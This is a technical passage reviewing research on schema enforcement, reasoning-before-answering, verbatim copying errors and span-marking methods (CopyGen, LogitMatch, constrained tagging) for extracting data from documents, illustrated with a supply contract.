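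Both rows use the same model and mask, but the mask helps in one and hurts in the other. In the second row, the proof still holds for the JSON answer alone, but it doesn't apply to the overall score because the mask removed outputs that the scorer would have accepted.

Ray's arithmetic problems show the same reversal in real data. Enforcing the schema lowered accuracy from 32.2% to 5.3% when a right answer counted in any form, but raised it from 3.3% to 5.3% when the output also had to be valid. About nine in ten of the right answers without enforcement were in outputs that broke the schema. Across all the problems, enforcement lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when any right answer counted and by 1.0 point when only valid outputs counted.

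Both ways of scoring can be reasonable. A purchasing department whose software accepts only valid JSON should use the stricter one, under which the mask did little harm. Enforcing the schema would lower accuracy for a department that could recover the answer from badly formatted output with a few lines of code.

The mask also makes wrong answers more likely to look right. In the example, the share of outputs that are valid but wrong rises from 35% to 50%, as does the share that are valid and right. Without the mask, the department would at least have noticed the 30% of outputs that its software couldn't read.

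The same explanation may apply to Verma's result for Llama. When the prompt only asked for JSON, the model could write reasoning before the opening bracket, and a lenient scorer would still find the answer. Enforced JSON would have prevented the model from reasoning first. Verma's chapter gives neither the schema nor the scoring rule, so this is a guess.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested their argument on eleven open models. In one condition, they prompted the models for JSON with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The scorer counted an output as wrong if the model wrote text before the JSON or wrapped it in a Markdown code fence (the row of backticks that marks text as code). The table gives the results on school maths.

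| Model | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% |

Gemma could still do arithmetic, but only 0.2% of its outputs parsed under the strict rule. For Qwen3-8B, 62.6% of outputs parsed. If all its correct answers were among those, about 91% of the parsed outputs were correct, the same accuracy as when the format was enforced.

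Both this study and Verma's tested Qwen3-8B on the same kind of problem. Enforcement raised its score from 56.7% to 90.9% in one and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.9% in the other. The results differ mainly because the scores without enforcement were so far apart, and strict scoring probably accounts for most of that gap.

### What the proof doesn't cover

One of Ray's results is harder to explain by scoring. Qwen2.5 1.5B received 200 requests for calendar entries, each with the length, date and time of a meeting, the person to meet and the topic. The model had to copy these details into a JSON object. With instructions in the prompt to use JSON, every output was valid and 91.5% had the right details. With the schema enforced, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% had the right details.

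In 102 of the 104 wrong outputs, the only error was the length of the meeting, as when a request for 30 minutes became 180. The schema defined the length as a number and every other field as text.

This matters for extraction because the task is mostly copying. But an ideal mask is unlikely to have caused the loss, because it has nothing to block if the model already produces an acceptable output every time. The enforcing software probably accepted fewer outputs than the validator did. For example, many engines fix the order of the fields or the spacing between them, while a validator allows any order and spacing. Ray doesn't investigate the cause, and the result comes from one very small model. The result is still a good reason to compare the values in a sample of outputs with and without enforcement, even if validity is already 100%.

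The proof also assumes the reasoning is fixed. If the mask applies to the reasoning, it may block a useful line of thought or lead to a better one. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which usually raised accuracy but lowered it by 6.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B on a set of competition problems.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, explain why leaving out the reasoning lowers accuracy so much. A language model does a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token. If a schema allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to reach its answer in a fixed number of rounds, however long the source is. Some problems, such as deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, almost certainly need more rounds as the input gets longer.

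Written reasoning removes this limit because each new token adds a round of computation that can use the text already written. Banerjee and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the grammar G for the answer with a grammar RG, where R is a stretch of reasoning. Their proof of the limit covers only formats with a finite number of possible answers, so it doesn't apply to a schema with a free-text field before the answer.

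### Letting the model reason first

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. When Ray tested different interfaces with four small models, 26.8% of answers were correct under an enforced schema with only an answer field, and adding a field for a short rationale raised this to 36.5%. The order of the fields matters, as GPT-3.5's answers on the last-letter task showed.

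Reasoning in an enforced field isn't always as good as reasoning in free text. On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy for Llama 3 8B with an enforced reasoning field, compared with 71.0% when the model reasoned freely first. Kurt had earlier measured 77% with an enforced reasoning field on the same task, also using a Llama 3 8B model. Kurt's prompt included a worked example and Nguyen and colleagues' didn't, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. Newer models are less sensitive to the format. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% with the reasoning field and 95.7% with free reasoning.

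In two-step generation, the model first answers in free text, and a second request turns the answer into JSON. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same accuracy as free text for most models, though the second step introduced a few errors for Llama 3 8B. In Lee and colleagues' test, two steps significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened two. The average gain was 6.8 points, enough to recover most of the loss. However, two steps roughly double the number of tokens.

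A third approach, used by CRANE, keeps everything in one generation but starts without a mask. The prompt includes an instruction to put the answer between two markers, such as `<<` and `>>`. The software enforces the grammar only between these markers. Generation can switch between masked and unmasked output several times.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on maths problems that used names such as "start_hour" instead of numbers, so the answer was a formula. The table gives the share of correct formulas.

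| Model | Mask from the start | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

CRANE does better than free reasoning because the mask prevents syntax errors in formulas. The mask also blocks variable names that don't occur in the problem, so part of the gain comes from the constraint's information about which names are valid.

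*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal for the switch. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, which in the later experiments was the special token that normally ends a model's output. Instead of ending the output there, the software turns on the mask and has the model write the JSON. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

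The next table compares the three approaches on school maths. In each case, a mask enforces the final format and allows only a non-negative whole number as the answer.

| Model | Reasoning field | Two steps | Mask after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% |

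The method matters most for the weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, where free reasoning adds more than ten points. Free reasoning adds five or six points for Llama 3 8B, and the three methods are within about two points of each other for the two strongest models. For those two models, a reasoning field may be the best choice, since it needs neither a second request nor control over when the mask starts.

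Restricting the answer can also help, as long as the reasoning comes first. In one last-letter answer, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". When a rule required exactly four letters, it wrote "oyaa". Such rules raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on this task from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing JSON alone had made no difference. Some of these corrections are trivial, such as removing the spaces from "H E N E", which a program could do afterwards.

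Many models can also think before they begin their visible answer, so the mask can apply to the answer alone. Lee and colleagues found that thinking almost eliminated the loss on reasoning tasks. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B scored 11 points lower on the logic puzzles when it had to follow a format. With thinking on in both conditions, it scored about one point higher in the required format than in free text. But thinking was less dependable than two-step generation. It significantly improved results in 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened them in 11.

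### Which extraction fields need reasoning

None of these experiments used long documents, and most of the tasks were hard because they required reasoning. Many extraction fields don't require any. Suppose a longer version of the supply contract contains the following details.

| Field | Wording in the contract | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | "Baker - Lowe Ltd." | Copy the name |
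| Quantity | "1,200 units" | Copy the number without the comma |
| Delivery date | "3 November 2026" | Rewrite the date as 2026-11-03 |
| Payment date | "45 days after delivery" | Find the delivery date and count forward to 2026-12-18 |
| Total price | "€14.50 per unit" | Find the quantity and multiply |
| Warranty | "as in clause 9, subject to Annex B" | Follow two references and decide which text applies |

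The last three fields resemble the reasoning tasks. Each depends on an intermediate result, such as the delivery date. A schema that asks only for the final value is most likely to cause errors in these fields, because the model has to use the intermediate result without writing it down. Cross-references are the closest match to Banerjee and colleagues' theoretical example, since a chain of clauses and amendments is a small network of links.

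For the first three fields, the model needs to find the right passage in the source and copy or slightly rearrange it, so writing out the reasoning should add little. Lee and colleagues also expect smaller effects on simple extraction tasks, though they didn't test any.

The nearest evidence comes from Verma's test of tool calls, in which models chose a function and filled in its arguments from a user's request. Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost 25.3 points on school maths, got 55.5% of the calls right both with and without an enforced schema. Mistral 7B stayed at 54.5%. Qwen3-8B improved from 52.0% to 57.5%, probably because enforcement repaired calls that had the right content but didn't parse. Enforcement also hardly changed the accuracy of valid outputs in extraction from meeting transcripts. Ray's calendar test is the main exception.

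For most copied fields, then, the losses on maths problems aren't a good reason to avoid schema enforcement. They are a good reason to add working fields for values that need calculation. For the total price, the schema could require these fields in this order:

```json
{"quantity": 1200,
 "unit_price": 14.50,
 "total_working": "1200 × 14.50 = 17400",
 "total_price": 17400}
```

The department could also drop the last two fields and have a program multiply the first two. The model would then only have to extract numbers that appear in the contract, and the multiplication would always be right. A program can also calculate the payment date if the schema has fields for the delivery date and the number of days. This doesn't work for the warranty, where a person or a model has to read both passages and decide how they fit together.

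Two-step generation is less attractive for the supplier's name. If the second request contains only the model's first answer and not the contract, the model has to copy the name twice. The second step will not restore spaces that the first step dropped around a hyphen, and it could change a name that the first step copied correctly.

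## Why models reword text they were asked to copy

Copying the supplier's name takes no reasoning, and the name is in plain view in the contract. Models still get such copies wrong. Suppose the purchasing department asks for the contract's first sentence, word for word:

> Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver 1,200 units by 3 November 2026.

| What the model does | Output | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
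| Tidies the text | "Baker-Lowe Ltd. shall deliver 1,200 units by 3 November 2026." | None |
| Writes a likelier token | "Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver 1,200 units by 30 November 2026." | The deadline moves by 27 days |
| Stops early | "Baker - Lowe Ltd." | The duty to deliver is gone |
| Runs past the end | "… by 3 November 2026. Baker - Lowe Ltd. may subcontract." | The quotation includes an extra permission |
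| Jumps to a similar passage | "Baker - Lowe Ltd. may subcontract." | A permission replaces the duty |

The last three outputs all occur in the contract, so searching the source for them would not reveal the error.

### Corrections nobody asked for

Language models learn from text in which most words are spelled correctly, so the correct spelling is often more likely to come next even when the source has a typo. Semin and colleagues note that models also change capital letters and correct factual errors while copying. If a contract gave the delivery date as "3 November 2062", a model might write 2026. The parties probably meant 2026, but a lawyer would need to know about the error.

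Such corrections are easiest to measure when researchers plant the errors themselves. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) changed about 5% of the characters in 1,455 short documents and had 15 systems transcribe images of the pages. In one version they shuffled the inner letters of some words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". GPT-5.4 mini restored the correct spelling in 24.0% of the shuffled words it transcribed wrongly. For olmOCR, a model specialised in reading documents, the share was 58.6%. It was zero for Gemini 3 Flash and for two traditional programs that recognise text character by character.

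In a closer study of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the researchers highlighted a single word and asked the model to read it. The model restored the original spelling of 4.9% of the shuffled words but none of the words replaced with random letters. It restored up to 10% of shuffled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Shuffling a short word changed the model's internal representation less, so it stayed close to that of the correct word. The model gave more attention to a shuffled word than to the same word spelled correctly, so it had registered the change.

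Unusual text carries a similar risk. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of criminal-court opinions, reports occasional invented text, particularly around special characters and uncommon legal terms.

### Repeated passages

Repetition makes copying harder even when the source has no errors. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying long strings of two symbols and turning lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs well within the length they can process. On longer inputs, accuracy often fell well below 50%.

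Copying by context is easier for a model to learn than copying by position. The model matches the last few tokens it has written to the same sequence in the source and writes whatever comes next there, which works only if that sequence occurs once. To copy by position, it would have to fetch the 50th token of the source when it writes the 50th token of the copy. This rule is hard to learn because the distance between those two tokens depends on the length of the source.

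Wen and colleagues think models use a mixture of both methods. To test this, they repeated a short block of symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some symbols at random. The more repetitions they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. They also proved that a two-layer network can copy such strings by position, so the problem seems to come from what models learn in training rather than from a basic limit on what they can compute.

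The name "Baker - Lowe Ltd." occurs twice in the contract, so a model that copies by context could continue it with either "shall deliver" or "may subcontract". A current model will rarely choose the wrong one in such a short text, but mistakes are more likely in a long credit agreement, which repeats its defined terms and stock phrases many times.

Changes to the model's design can help. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row number and a column number, so that a source token and its copy share a column. After fine-tuning, their 1.4-billion-parameter model copied one kind of repetitive string almost perfectly. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. These models scored 4.1 points higher than ordinary models of the same size on a set of long-document tasks. Developers can't add either feature to a model they use through a vendor's interface.

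### Where copying errors cluster

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for exact copying in *When Copying Is Hard*, together with a method for improving it called CopyGen. The benchmark has four tasks:

| Source | Test cases | What the model has to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts filed with the US financial regulator | 141 | Several clauses, as strings in one JSON object |
| Scientific papers | 145 | A passage about methods or samples |
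| Python code | 229 | A block of code, after a short explanation |
| Random strings | 250 | An artificial encryption key many lines long |

The prompt always told the model to preserve the source wording exactly. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target, ignoring differences in blank lines, outer white space and some indentation in code. Three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, averaged 51.9% accuracy.

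The models always wrote their highest-scoring token, so these errors weren't bad luck in sampling. To see how close the decisions were, the researchers compared logits, the raw scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities:

margin = logit of the source token − logit of its strongest rival

In the earlier example, the correct space and hyphen after "Baker" had a probability of 0.6, and the bare hyphen had 0.3. The margin is the logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. If the two probabilities were swapped, the margin would be −0.69, and the model would write "Baker-Lowe" every time.

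Most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin. When a model changed a token in the middle of a passage, the correct token had usually scored only slightly lower than the one the model chose. In one random string, "IPv" became "Ipv" because the correct token's margin was just below zero. When a model copied past the end of a passage, the next source token had usually scored only slightly higher than the token that would have ended the copy. After "2026." in the contract, for example, the model should close the quotation, but "Baker" might score slightly higher than the quotation mark.

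### CopyGen's three decisions

CopyGen leaves the model's weights alone and adds three small trained networks, one for each decision about copying.

1. **When to copy.** The software finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If the run has at least five tokens, a network decides whether to start copying.
2. **How far to copy.** Another network predicts how many more source tokens to propose. For scientific papers and Qwen3-8B, the median proposal was 197 tokens.
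3. **When to stop.** The model scores every proposed token, and the last network adds a correction of up to 8 points in either direction to each margin. The software keeps the tokens up to the first one whose corrected margin isn't above zero. In the same test, the median length it kept was 140 tokens.

Suppose the output so far is "Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver 1,200 units by" and the proposal continues with "3 November 2026. Baker - Lowe". If "3" has a margin of −0.3 because "30" scores slightly higher, a correction of +1 keeps the right date. If the second "Baker" has a margin of +0.4, a correction of −1 correctly ends the copy before that word.

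Adding 1 to the margin of every source token raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three real-world tasks only from 58.0% to 59.5%, because a fixed rule can't distinguish a weak token inside a passage from the end of the passage. The learned correction raised the average to 72.9%, because the network also uses the model's internal state to make that distinction.

CopyGen is designed for long passages. "Baker - Lowe Ltd." is only about five tokens long, so the model would have written most or all of the name before CopyGen could start.

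### What the results mean for constraints

The table gives the share of exact copies, averaged over the three open models. Fine-tuning here means training a small set of added weights on examples of the same task. The copying mask blocks tokens that don't continue a passage in the source.

| Method | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
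| Copying mask | 0.0% | 62.5% | 89.4% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| CopyGen | 23.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0% | 90.6% | 98.3% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3% | 90.8% | 99.0% | 95.7% | 95.2% |

CopyGen is clearly better than the unaided models. It is also much faster, at 901 tokens per second compared with 59, because it can accept a whole passage in one step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliable copying needs explicit control during decoding, but their fine-tuning results don't fit that conclusion well. Fine-tuning raised the average by 39 points without constraining decoding. CopyGen raised it by 18 after its networks were trained on the same kind of examples.

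CopyGen improved the fine-tuned models almost entirely on random strings, and mostly for the smallest model. Across all three models, it produced one more correct output on the contracts and one more on the papers. A department that can fine-tune a model on several hundred examples would therefore gain very little from CopyGen on ordinary prose.

The copying mask did well on code but no better than the model alone on papers and random strings. It can keep the output within the source, but it can't identify where the requested passage begins and ends. On contracts it failed every time because it didn't account for the output format. The clauses had to go inside JSON strings, where a line break becomes a backslash and the letter n, and a mask that allows only the contract's own text would block those characters.

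### Why the contract scores were so low

Without fine-tuning, the three models scored between 5.7% and 19.2% on contracts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in the test, reached 56.0%. These scores probably understate how well the models copied, because each answer contained several clauses and an error in any of them made the whole answer wrong. With four clauses, as in the paper's example, a model that copied 87% of clauses perfectly would get all four right only 57% of the time if the errors were independent.

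The scorer also compared the JSON as text, so an answer with perfect clauses could presumably fail because of a code fence or different spacing between fields. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many outputs failed because of formatting, but other results in the paper give some clues.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied 99.2% of the random strings correctly, so it had little trouble reproducing long sequences of characters. Training CopyGen on papers and code, but not contracts, left Qwen3-8B's contract score unchanged at 16.3%. Similar training without papers raised its score on papers from 77.2% to 85.5%, almost as much as training that included them. General copying skill therefore carried over to papers but not to contracts. Fine-tuning on 658 contract examples raised Qwen3-8B's contract score to 96.5%. These results suggest that much of the problem lay in conventions specific to the contract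 task.

In the paper's example of those conventions, the prompt asks for the clause headed "CHOICE OF LAW.", but the correct answer must start with the section number, "10.12." Another clause has a stray filing number, "201380721_5", in the middle of a sentence. Leaving it out would be a copying error under the benchmark's rules, though a human assistant might well leave it out too.

Most of the low contract score therefore probably comes from the form of the answer and unclear expectations, but some of it likely comes from the model tidying the text. Parsing the JSON and scoring each clause separately would show how much.

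The target answers may not always be exact copies of the source. In the printed example for scientific papers, the correct answer leaves out a citation number, "[33]", that appears in the source. If the test data also leave out citation numbers, a model that copied the passage perfectly would fail.

### How often models obey an instruction to quote

Developers who can't change the decoding can only ask the model for exact wording. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from research papers. Its prompt is about as explicit as possible: "Never paraphrase, modify, or add to the original text."

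Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, tested how well open models follow this kind of instruction. They collected 186 claims in Czech or Slovak, each with a text containing evidence for it. The models had to copy the shortest passages that supported the claim verbatim into a JSON list. Mixtral 8x7B gave invalid answers for 61.8% of the claims, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 did so for more than half. Qwen2.5 72B had the lowest error rate.

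Larger models generally did better, but Llama 3.1 8B had about as many invalid answers as DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters. Size also explains Mixtral's result less well than Jarolím and colleagues suggest. They count it among the smallest models, but it has about 47 billion parameters in total.

When the models copied correctly, they chose sensible passages. The best two models reached F1 scores of 55 and 56 against one set of human annotations, while the two sets of human annotations scored 48 against each other. The comparison leaves out the invalid answers, which may have been the harder cases. The human annotators highlighted passages with a mouse, so they couldn't misquote the text.

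Newer models are much better at quoting. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and support each claim with a short verbatim quotation. The table shows how a program rated the quotations from six of the models.

| Model | Exact | Accepted with small differences | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
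| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7% | 17.1% | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 10.4% | 33.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 24.2% | 31.0% |

The program also rejected a quotation if the model named the wrong section of the guideline, so not every rejected quotation was reworded. The best models quoted almost perfectly without a constraint. This is compatible with the failures that Wen and colleagues found, because they tested long strings designed to be repetitive, while Claude Opus 5's quotations averaged 176 characters of ordinary prose.

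The wording of the instruction can strongly affect weaker models. In the CopyGen benchmark, one paraphrase of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score on scientific papers from 77.2% to 55.9%, while another left it almost unchanged.

### Harmless and harmful differences

In the clinical test, the program ignored capital letters, the style of dashes and quotation marks, extra spaces and the guideline's reference numbers. It also accepted an ellipsis if the pieces of text on either side appeared in the section in the right order.

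These rules are sensible for most medical prose, but they don't reliably separate harmless changes from harmful ones. On the supply contract, they would accept this quotation:

> Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall … subcontract.

The quote with the ellipsis would pass because both pieces are in the contract and in the right order, even though the omission turns a permission to subcontract into a duty. "Baker-Lowe Ltd." would probably fail, although the change is harmless, because the program shortens runs of spaces but doesn't remove single spaces around a hyphen.

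A similarity score has the same weakness, because a small edit can change the meaning more than a larger one. Changing "3 November" to "30 November" adds one character, while tidying the supplier's name removes two. A person needs to check any difference in dates, amounts and words such as "shall", "may" and "not", even if only one word has changed.

### Whether asking for a quotation reduces invention

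Many developers ask for a supporting quotation, hoping the model will fabricate less. A direct test would run the same extraction with and without the request and count the fabricated values in each. The available studies don't run this test, but they measure related things.

The closest test of whether quoting prevents invention is in *VeriCite* (2025), which describes a question-answering system that drafts an answer, selects supporting evidence and combines the two. Without the evidence step, Llama 3 8B's answers were substantially less accurate. But that step also supplies statements for the final answer, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that quoting alone prevents invention.

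The clinical test shows that an exact quotation can leave part of a claim unsupported. Claude Opus 5 attached at least one verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation supported only the aspirin and the dose. Across the 14 models, the share of quoted claims with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%. A language model judged the support, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70.

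Most of the unsupported details were in the text that Claude Opus 5 had read, but it hadn't quoted enough of that text to support them. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the same sections, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. With the supply contract, a model would make the same mistake if it reported that Baker - Lowe Ltd. must deliver 1,200 units and may subcontract, but quoted only the first sentence. Most models did better when told that their quotations must support every point of a claim.

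Models can also check quotations written by others, but they may need explicit instructions to do it properly. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, using a prompt that told them to check whether the quoted words appear on the cited page and whether that page supports the claim. The prompt raised recall on the hard cases by 9.7 to 27.8 points on one dataset and by 6.5 to 35.5 on another. GPT-5 gained 14.1 points on cases with verbatim quotations and 10.5 on cases without, so the prompt helped with more than matching words. A purchasing department can use a program to match the words, since it does this without error, and have a model or a person judge whether the quoted sentence supports the value.

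## Constraints that tie each span to the source

The same schema has to work for all 5,000 contracts, so it accepts any string as the supplier's name. To ensure that the model copies the name from the contract, the software has to check the contract's text while the model generates its output.

### Why a grammar can't describe copying

Schemas compile into finite automata or context-free grammars, and neither can express the rule "repeat this text". Enforcing that rule is like joining the source and the output into one string and accepting it only if the second half repeats the first. Formal language theory calls the set of such strings the copy language, {ww}, where w can be any string. A parser for a context-free grammar stores symbols on a stack and must remove the most recent one first. After reading "abc", it has c on top, so it can check that "cba" follows, but to check that "abc" follows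 it would need the a at the bottom first. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, point out that a grammar fixed in advance can therefore enforce a schema but can't ensure that the output copies the source.

A developer could list every possible span of a known source as a permitted value. The two sentences of the contract have 98 characters and therefore 98 × 99 / 2 = 4,851 spans, but a contract of 40,000 characters has about 800 million. Listing only whole sentences would shorten the list, but the vendor would still have to compile a new schema for every contract. Neither list is an option for medical records at Anthropic, which tells customers to keep protected health information out of schemas, including their lists of permitted values, because compiled schemas don't have the same protection as messages.

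### Three ways to mark a span

Semin and colleagues divide the existing methods into tagging, indexing and matching. Suppose a purchasing department wants to highlight the company that may subcontract. The correct span is the second "Baker - Lowe Ltd." in the contract.

| Method | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver 1,200 units by 3 November 2026. <party>Baker - Lowe Ltd.</party> may subcontract.` | The model has to copy everything |
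| Indexing | `[64:81] = party` | The model has to count characters |
| Matching | `{"text": "Baker - Lowe Ltd.", "label": "party"}` | The text fits two places |

Positions start at zero, and the second number is the position just after the span. Tagging and indexing both identify the second mention, but matching does so only if the output also has a field for the occurrence, such as `"occurrence": 2`.

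The methods also differ in length. With n characters in the source, m spans and an average span length of l, Semin and colleagues estimate the length of the output in characters for their own formats:

- tagging: n + 28m
- indexing: 17m
- matching: 13 + m(29 + l)

For the single span in the contract, tagging needs 126 characters, indexing needs 17 and matching needs 59. If the contract had 40,000 characters, tagging would need 40,028, while the other two would stay the same.

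### How the three methods compare

Semin and colleagues tested the methods on four tasks. Three were to find names in 7,523 texts in many languages, grammatical errors in 504 essays by learners of English, and errors in 867 translations. The fourth task was artificial and had many repeated spans. It used 1,000 sequences of about 100 random words each, and the models had to find patterns under a condition, such as every word followed by "dry" unless "house" came before it.

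The study used four open models and GPT-5-mini. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1 scores, with credit only for characters that also have the right label.

| Method | Names | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 74.3% | 37.4% | 12.2% | 73.0% |
| Indexing | 38.3% | 7.7% | 8.0% | 48.8% |
| Indexing with numbered words | 78.9% | 27.1% | 11.3% | 83.2% |
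| Matching | 79.0% | 22.4% | 12.1% | 48.4% |
| Matching with occurrence number | 79.5% | 26.7% | 12.3% | 76.4% |

Asking for character positions alone worked badly because a model processes tokens, not characters, so its input doesn't directly indicate that "Baker" has five letters. Many of the positions fell in the middle of words or outside the text.

Letting Qwen3-8B reason first raised its score on names with bare positions from 19.1% to 69.8%. The model sometimes counted through the text one character at a time, and some of these counts ran so long that it reached its output limit before answering.

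Numbering the words is a simpler remedy. The contract would then begin `0::Baker 6::- 8::Lowe 13::Ltd.`, and the model could read the positions instead of counting. GPT-5-mini did well with this format, but Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored only 33.7% on names. Semin and colleagues suspect that the inserted numbers make the text harder for weaker models to understand.

They found tagging the most consistent method overall. It scored highest on grammar errors with all five models, partly because the correct span has a length of zero where a learner has left out a word. A pair of tags can mark that point, but matching has no text to return, so the models had to give the preceding word instead. On the pattern search, however, Qwen3-8B scored 40.2% with tagging and 70.1% with matching plus an occurrence number.

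The occurrence number made little difference for names, which seldom recur in these short texts. It probably matters more in contracts, which repeat the parties' names and other defined terms many times.

Semin and colleagues also repeated the matching tests with an enforced schema and got mixed results. GPT-5-mini fell from 79.0% to 77.2% on names and from 48.4% to 43.5% on the pattern search, but with the occurrence number, enforcement raised its pattern search score from 76.4% to 85.6%. The researchers noticed that models without an enforced schema sometimes wrote some reasoning before the JSON, although the prompt hadn't asked for it, and that the schema prevented this text and any benefit it brought.

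### Enforcing the copy in one field

Enforced quotation is older than most tools for enforcing schemas. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind. The model wrote a claim, the title of a web page and a supporting quotation, separated by special markers. Once the model opened the quotation, the software blocked every token that would not continue a verbatim passage from the retrieved pages. Without this constraint, the fine-tuned model copied its quotations exactly about 75% of the time.

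An early comparison showed that an exact quotation could still be poor evidence. The researchers gave an untrained version of the model 121 explanatory questions. When the model wrote the quotation itself under the mask, human raters found 20.7% of the answers both plausible and supported. When the model wrote only the answer and a program picked the most similar passage, the share was 42.1%. The second method had an advantage because the program could choose among eight attempts based on different search results. Training the model on human judgments and choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share to 66.9%.

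LogitMatch, the method that Semin and colleagues developed, applies a similar mask inside a JSON field. It has three modes:

| Mode | When it applies | What the software allows |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Outside the field for the span's text | Any token, or any token that fits the schema |
| Select | At the first token of the span | Any token that occurs in the source |
| Copy | At every later token of the span | The text that comes next in the source, or a closing quotation mark |

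Suppose that, on the contract, the model chooses "Baker" in select mode, then gives the bare hyphen a probability of 0.6, the correct space and hyphen 0.3, and the closing quotation mark 0.1. Copy mode blocks the bare hyphen. After rescaling, the correct continuation has a probability of 0.75 and the quotation mark 0.25. The model can no longer write "Baker-Lowe Ltd.", but in one run out of four it truncates the name to "Baker".

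As with schema enforcement, the software has to allow tokens that contain both the end of the span and some of the JSON after it. LogitMatch needs no training and relies on the model to end each copy, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained CopyGen to detect where a copy should end.

The next table shows the F1 scores for matching with an occurrence number, first without LogitMatch and then with it.

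| Model | Names | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% → 72.4% | 15.4% → 21.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 78.3% → 75.2% | 18.6% → 24.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.6% → 79.1% | 20.8% → 20.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.2% → 89.8% | 38.6% → 45.1% |

Semin and colleagues report an improvement on both tasks, but on names only Gemma improved in this comparison. The scoring may explain some of the losses. A span that isn't found in the source doesn't lower precision, but LogitMatch makes the model output a passage that is in the source, which counts as an error if it is wrong.

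### Enforcing a copy of the whole source

Semin and colleagues also tried to put a mask on tagging but gave up because of tokens that straddle the border between text and tags. Štulc and Drchal solved this problem later in 2026 with a method they call constrained tagging. If x is the source and y the output, the software ensures that

strip(y) = x

where strip removes the tags. The software also allows only labels from a given list.

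A cursor marks how much of the source the model has copied. At each step, the model may either continue copying from the cursor or write part of a valid tag. When the model opens a tag, the cursor's position is recorded as the start of the span. In the contract, a tag before the second "Baker - Lowe Ltd." opens at position 64, so the software doesn't have to search for the name or infer which mention the model tagged.

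To find the tokens that continue the source, the software uses a trie, a tree whose branches spell out every token in the vocabulary. With the cursor before "Baker", it follows the branches for B, a, k, e and r and collects each token that ends along the way, such as "B", "Bak" and "Baker". The search takes no longer in a long contract than in a short one. Here are some of the tokens it would allow and block if the labels were SUPPLIER and DATE:

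| Output so far | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `Baker`, `B`, the start of a tag | `The`, the end of the output |
| `<SPAN><LABEL>` | The start of `SUPPLIER` or `DATE` | The start of any other label |
| `<SPAN><LABEL>SUPPLIER</LABEL>Baker` | ` -`, the start of a closing tag | `-`, ` Street` |
| The complete contract, with all tags closed | The end of the output | Any further text |

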